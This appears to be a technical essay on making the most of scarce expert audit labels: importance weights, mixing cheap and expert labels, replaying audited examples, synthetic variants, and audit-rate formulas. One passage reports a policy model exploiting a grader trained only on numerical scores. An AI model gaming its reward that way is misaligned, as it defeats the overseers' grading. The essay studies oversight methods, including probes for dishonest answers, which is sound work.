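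In a linear regression on 101 artificial points, the weights gave a nearly optimal line after only a few labels, but they didn't help with neural networks. Farquhar and colleagues trained a small Bayesian network, which learns a distribution over its parameters instead of single values, on images of handwritten digits. The network had about 80,000 parameters. They started with 10 labelled images and added one at a time, favoring images whose labels would be most informative. The weights removed the bias from the estimated loss of a fixed model and also reduced its variance. But networks trained with the weights had a slightly higher test loss and lower accuracy than those trained without them. In three variations of the experiment, the weights made no difference or did slight harm.

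Farquhar and colleagues explain this by two opposing errors in the training loss. The learner picks hard examples, so their average loss is higher than that of the whole pool. The network also overfits the examples it trains on, which makes their loss lower than the loss on new examples. For the digits, the two errors were about equally large and partly canceled out. The weights removed the selection error and left the overfitting error. In the linear regression, overfitting was negligible, so removing the selection error helped. On a set of clothing images, the overfitting error was much larger than the selection error, so the weights hardly mattered.

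The weighted networks did worse than the unweighted ones. Fading can't fully explain this, because a network whose importance weights have lost their effect should do as well as an unweighted one. Still, the networks had at most a few dozen to a few hundred labels, and the differences were small.

A uniform audit has no selection error to correct. In the audit that favored flagged outputs, dropping the weights might not hurt training, but Farquhar and colleagues expect the weights to matter more when the data are highly unbalanced, as they are here. They recommend the weights with little reservation for evaluating a finished model, because the model can't overfit during a test.

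### Splitting a budget between cheap and expert labels

A trainer can also give expert labels more influence by using them last. Mallen and Belrose fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters first on cheap labels from a much smaller model, then on a separate set of expert-quality labels. They don't mention giving the expert labels extra weight or repeating them. They priced expert labels at $1 each and cheap labels at $0.10, and looked for the best mix at each budget on three yes-or-no language tasks.

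| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of cheap labels in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | All |
| $65 | 70% | All |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | None |

Cheap labels are worth buying until the model has learned most of what it can from them, after which expert labels are the better purchase. At these prices, the audit's 500 expert labels and 9,500 cheap ones would cost $1,450. Mallen and Belrose found that the best mixture at about that budget contained few cheap labels. But they drew from a pool with equal numbers of examples from each class, so 500 expert labels would have included about 250 of each. The audit's 500 expert labels include only 10 bad outputs, so the model can learn much less from them about the rare class.

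Having experts label the examples the model was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of $257, but made no difference at the other budgets. Model size mattered more. On MMLU, 256 or 1,024 expert labels brought out most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but did not reliably do so for an 8-billion-parameter model.

Ye and Benton used their expert labels for the grader that rewards the model. In one of their two tasks, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to write short stories, and a larger language model stood in for the human expert. They measured each method's improvement as a percentage of the improvement achieved by using the expert's score for every story.

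| Expert-graded stories at the start | Added at each update | Use of each story | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 10,000 | 3 epochs | About 100% |
| 9,000 | 4,500 | 3 epochs | About 80% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 9 epochs | About 80% |
| 3,000 | 1,500 | 3 epochs, up to 3 rewritten explanations per story | About 80% |

A grader trained for 9 epochs on 3,000 expert-labeled stories did about as well as one trained for 3 epochs on 9,000. Both trained on 27,000 examples at the start. Rewriting worked as well as exact repetition. To rewrite, the grader wrote new explanations of each score while it could see the expert's feedback, then trained on them. The comparison is rough, because Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice and unstable training hurt the results in all of the smaller settings.

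The content of the expert's feedback mattered more than how often the grader saw it. A grader trained only on the expert's numerical scores, with as many stories as in the largest setting, failed within 200 steps of every update because the model learned to exploit it. Recording a reason with each verdict may therefore help an auditor more than recording only the verdict and repeating it. Ye and Benton also tried selecting stories on which the grader was inconsistent or disagreed with the expert, but this did no better than random selection. They tested this only for feedback in the grader's prompt, which had room for 5 to 10 examples.

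### Copies and synthetic variants

*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) includes a control that matters for audits. In its experiments with fine-tuning on math problems, which used the optimizers AdamW and Muon, repeating the 38% of examples that a small model had found hardest improved the results. To test whether the gain came only from the additional training steps, the researchers also repeated the same number of randomly chosen examples. This gave about the same result as no repetition, and repeating easy examples made the model worse.

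Replaying randomly audited examples could still help, even though the control also repeated examples chosen at random. All the math problems in the control had labels of the same quality, so repeating a random one emphasized nothing new. An audited output has a verdict that the unaudited ones lack, and replaying it gives that verdict more weight. The control does suggest that moderate repetition over three epochs does little harm.

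The researchers also had a language model write variants of the hard problems. Training on the variants helped, but less than training on exact copies, and combining the two worked best. Only about half of the variants were still hard by the researchers' test. Similarly, if only an expert can see what is wrong with a bad output from an audit, a model that rewrites it may remove the flaw without anyone noticing, leaving the variant with the wrong label.

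Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, used even fewer examples. They trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, to detect spam emails or dishonest answers. Each probe was trained on 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or all the available negatives (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty). Using all the negatives raised the ROC-AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. The gain almost vanished with 50 to 150 positives, and it didn't clearly carry over to spam text messages, which the probes hadn't been trained on.

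For their linear probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim weighted the loss by class, which they found worked better than sampling the rare class more often. With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, each positive has 175 times the weight of each negative. Weights this large could keep their effect because the probes also had a penalty on large parameters.

In the image experiments, removing most of the larger group worked best, but those datasets contained a misleading feature. The spam and honesty data were designed without one, so discarding negatives only discarded information. If a trainer used the 9,990 outputs without a bad verdict as negatives for a probe, about 190 of them (2%) would actually be bad. A probe with a penalty may tolerate these wrong labels better than a large network that memorizes every label.

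Tyagi and Heimersheim then asked a language model to write more spam from the few real examples. With one synthetic email for each real one, the five best probes gained 0.026 in ROC-AUC and caught 10 percentage points more spam at a false-alarm rate of 1%, about as much improvement as doubling the number of real examples gave. When synthetic emails brought the total to 10 or 20 times the number of real ones, performance dropped, especially for probes that started with very few real emails. The researchers suspect that the probes learned the style of the generated text, and they found that some of the emails were nearly identical. One type of probe kept improving even at 20 times, so the safe amount of synthetic data depends on the type of probe.

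### What exact repetition costs

Repeating some training examples many times can harm a model's performance on other data. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained language models on text in which a small portion was repeated many times. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times made a model with 800 million parameters perform about as well as one half its size, even though 90% of the text it was trained on was unique. They suspect that the damage is worst when the model is just able to memorize the copies, because this uses much of its capacity. Repetition especially harmed the parts of the network that continue patterns from earlier in a text, which help the model handle new material.

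Repetition did less damage in newer fine-tuning experiments. Repeating random math problems did no visible harm, and nine epochs did not seriously hurt Ye and Benton's grader. These models had already learned from large amounts of text, and they were trained on each example fewer than ten or so times. An audit with replay can easily exceed that. Repeating each of 500 audited outputs 20 times per epoch for 10 epochs trains the network on each one 200 times, and classifiers trained long enough under replay lost accuracy on their worst group. Giving each output a weight of 20 instead produces the same expected gradient, so it should encourage memorization about as much. To notice the damage, a trainer also has to test the model on tasks unrelated to the audit.

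### One more copy or one more audit

In the audit of 10,000 outputs, training on another copy of an audited output takes one gradient computation and no expert time. Another audit takes an expert's time and has a 2% chance of finding a bad output, so finding each additional bad output takes 50 reviews on average. One more audit reduces the variance of 3,800 in the estimated number of bad outputs by about 8, while another copy doesn't change it.

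Suppose also that 20 of the 200 bad outputs share a particular flaw. The 500 audits then have a 36% chance of missing all 20, in which case the network can't learn about the flaw from copies of other outputs.

| Choice | Bad outputs the expert has found | Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance of missing the flaw entirely | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the 500 audited outputs 20 times | 10 | 62 | 36% | 9,500 gradient computations per epoch |
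| Audit 500 more outputs | 20 | 42 | 12% | 500 expert reviews |
| Add 10 synthetic variants of the bad outputs | 10 | 62 | 36% | 10 generated texts, ideally with an expert's review of each |

If the spam result carried over, the 10 synthetic variants would improve a classifier about as much as the 500 additional reviews, because both double the number of bad examples. This is probably too optimistic for flaws that only experts can see. But even if an expert had to check every variant, that would take 10 reviews instead of 500. The variants can only add examples of the kinds of failure the audit has already found.

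Repeating the audited examples is better than buying new audits while the model hasn't yet learned from the expert labels it has. A large network can fit 10 bad outputs within a few epochs, after which further copies mostly make it more confident. New audits also outweigh the cheap labels slowly. After 500 more audits, the expert has found 20 bad outputs, and about 180 others still have the wrong cheap label. If audits found bad outputs at a constant rate, the two numbers would be equal only after 5,000 audits.

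Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, calculate how many audits are worth buying when the goal is to measure average quality. Let V be the variance of the expert's ratings, E the average squared error of the cheap rating, and c the price of a cheap rating divided by that of an expert's. The best uniform audit rate is

√(c · E/(V − E)),

as long as E is less than V/(1 + c). Otherwise the cheap rating isn't worth using, and the whole budget should go to the expert. In the running example, V is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. A cheap check that labels everything as good has E = 0.02, which is above the limit, so it contributes nothing to the estimate.

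A check that caught half of the bad outputs without false alarms would have E = 0.01. An audit rate of 5% would then be best if an expert's review cost about 400 times as much as the check. Correcting this check with 500 random audits would reduce the standard deviation from 62 to 44, nearly as much as doubling the number of audits without the check. The formula requires an estimate of E before the audit begins, and Angelopoulos and colleagues list this cold start among the practical difficulties.

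They recommend auditing each group of outputs at a rate proportional to the square root of the cheap check's expected squared error in that group when the evaluator can tell where the check is likely to be wrong. If the check passes everything, the expected squared error is the share of bad outputs, which is 15% among the flagged outputs and 0.6% among the others. The flagged outputs should therefore have an audit rate about 5.2 times as high as the others, which assigns them 183 of the 500 audits. The standard deviation is then 45, compared with 47 for an even split.

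The split of audits that is best for measurement is worse for training on bad outputs, because it finds only about 29 of them on average, while an even split finds about 39. Another audit of a flagged output finds a bad one 15% of the time, so finding each one takes about 7 reviews instead of 50. A trainer who wants more bad examples can therefore use the next reviews on flagged outputs, but the remaining outputs must keep a known audit rate above zero for the weights to remain valid.
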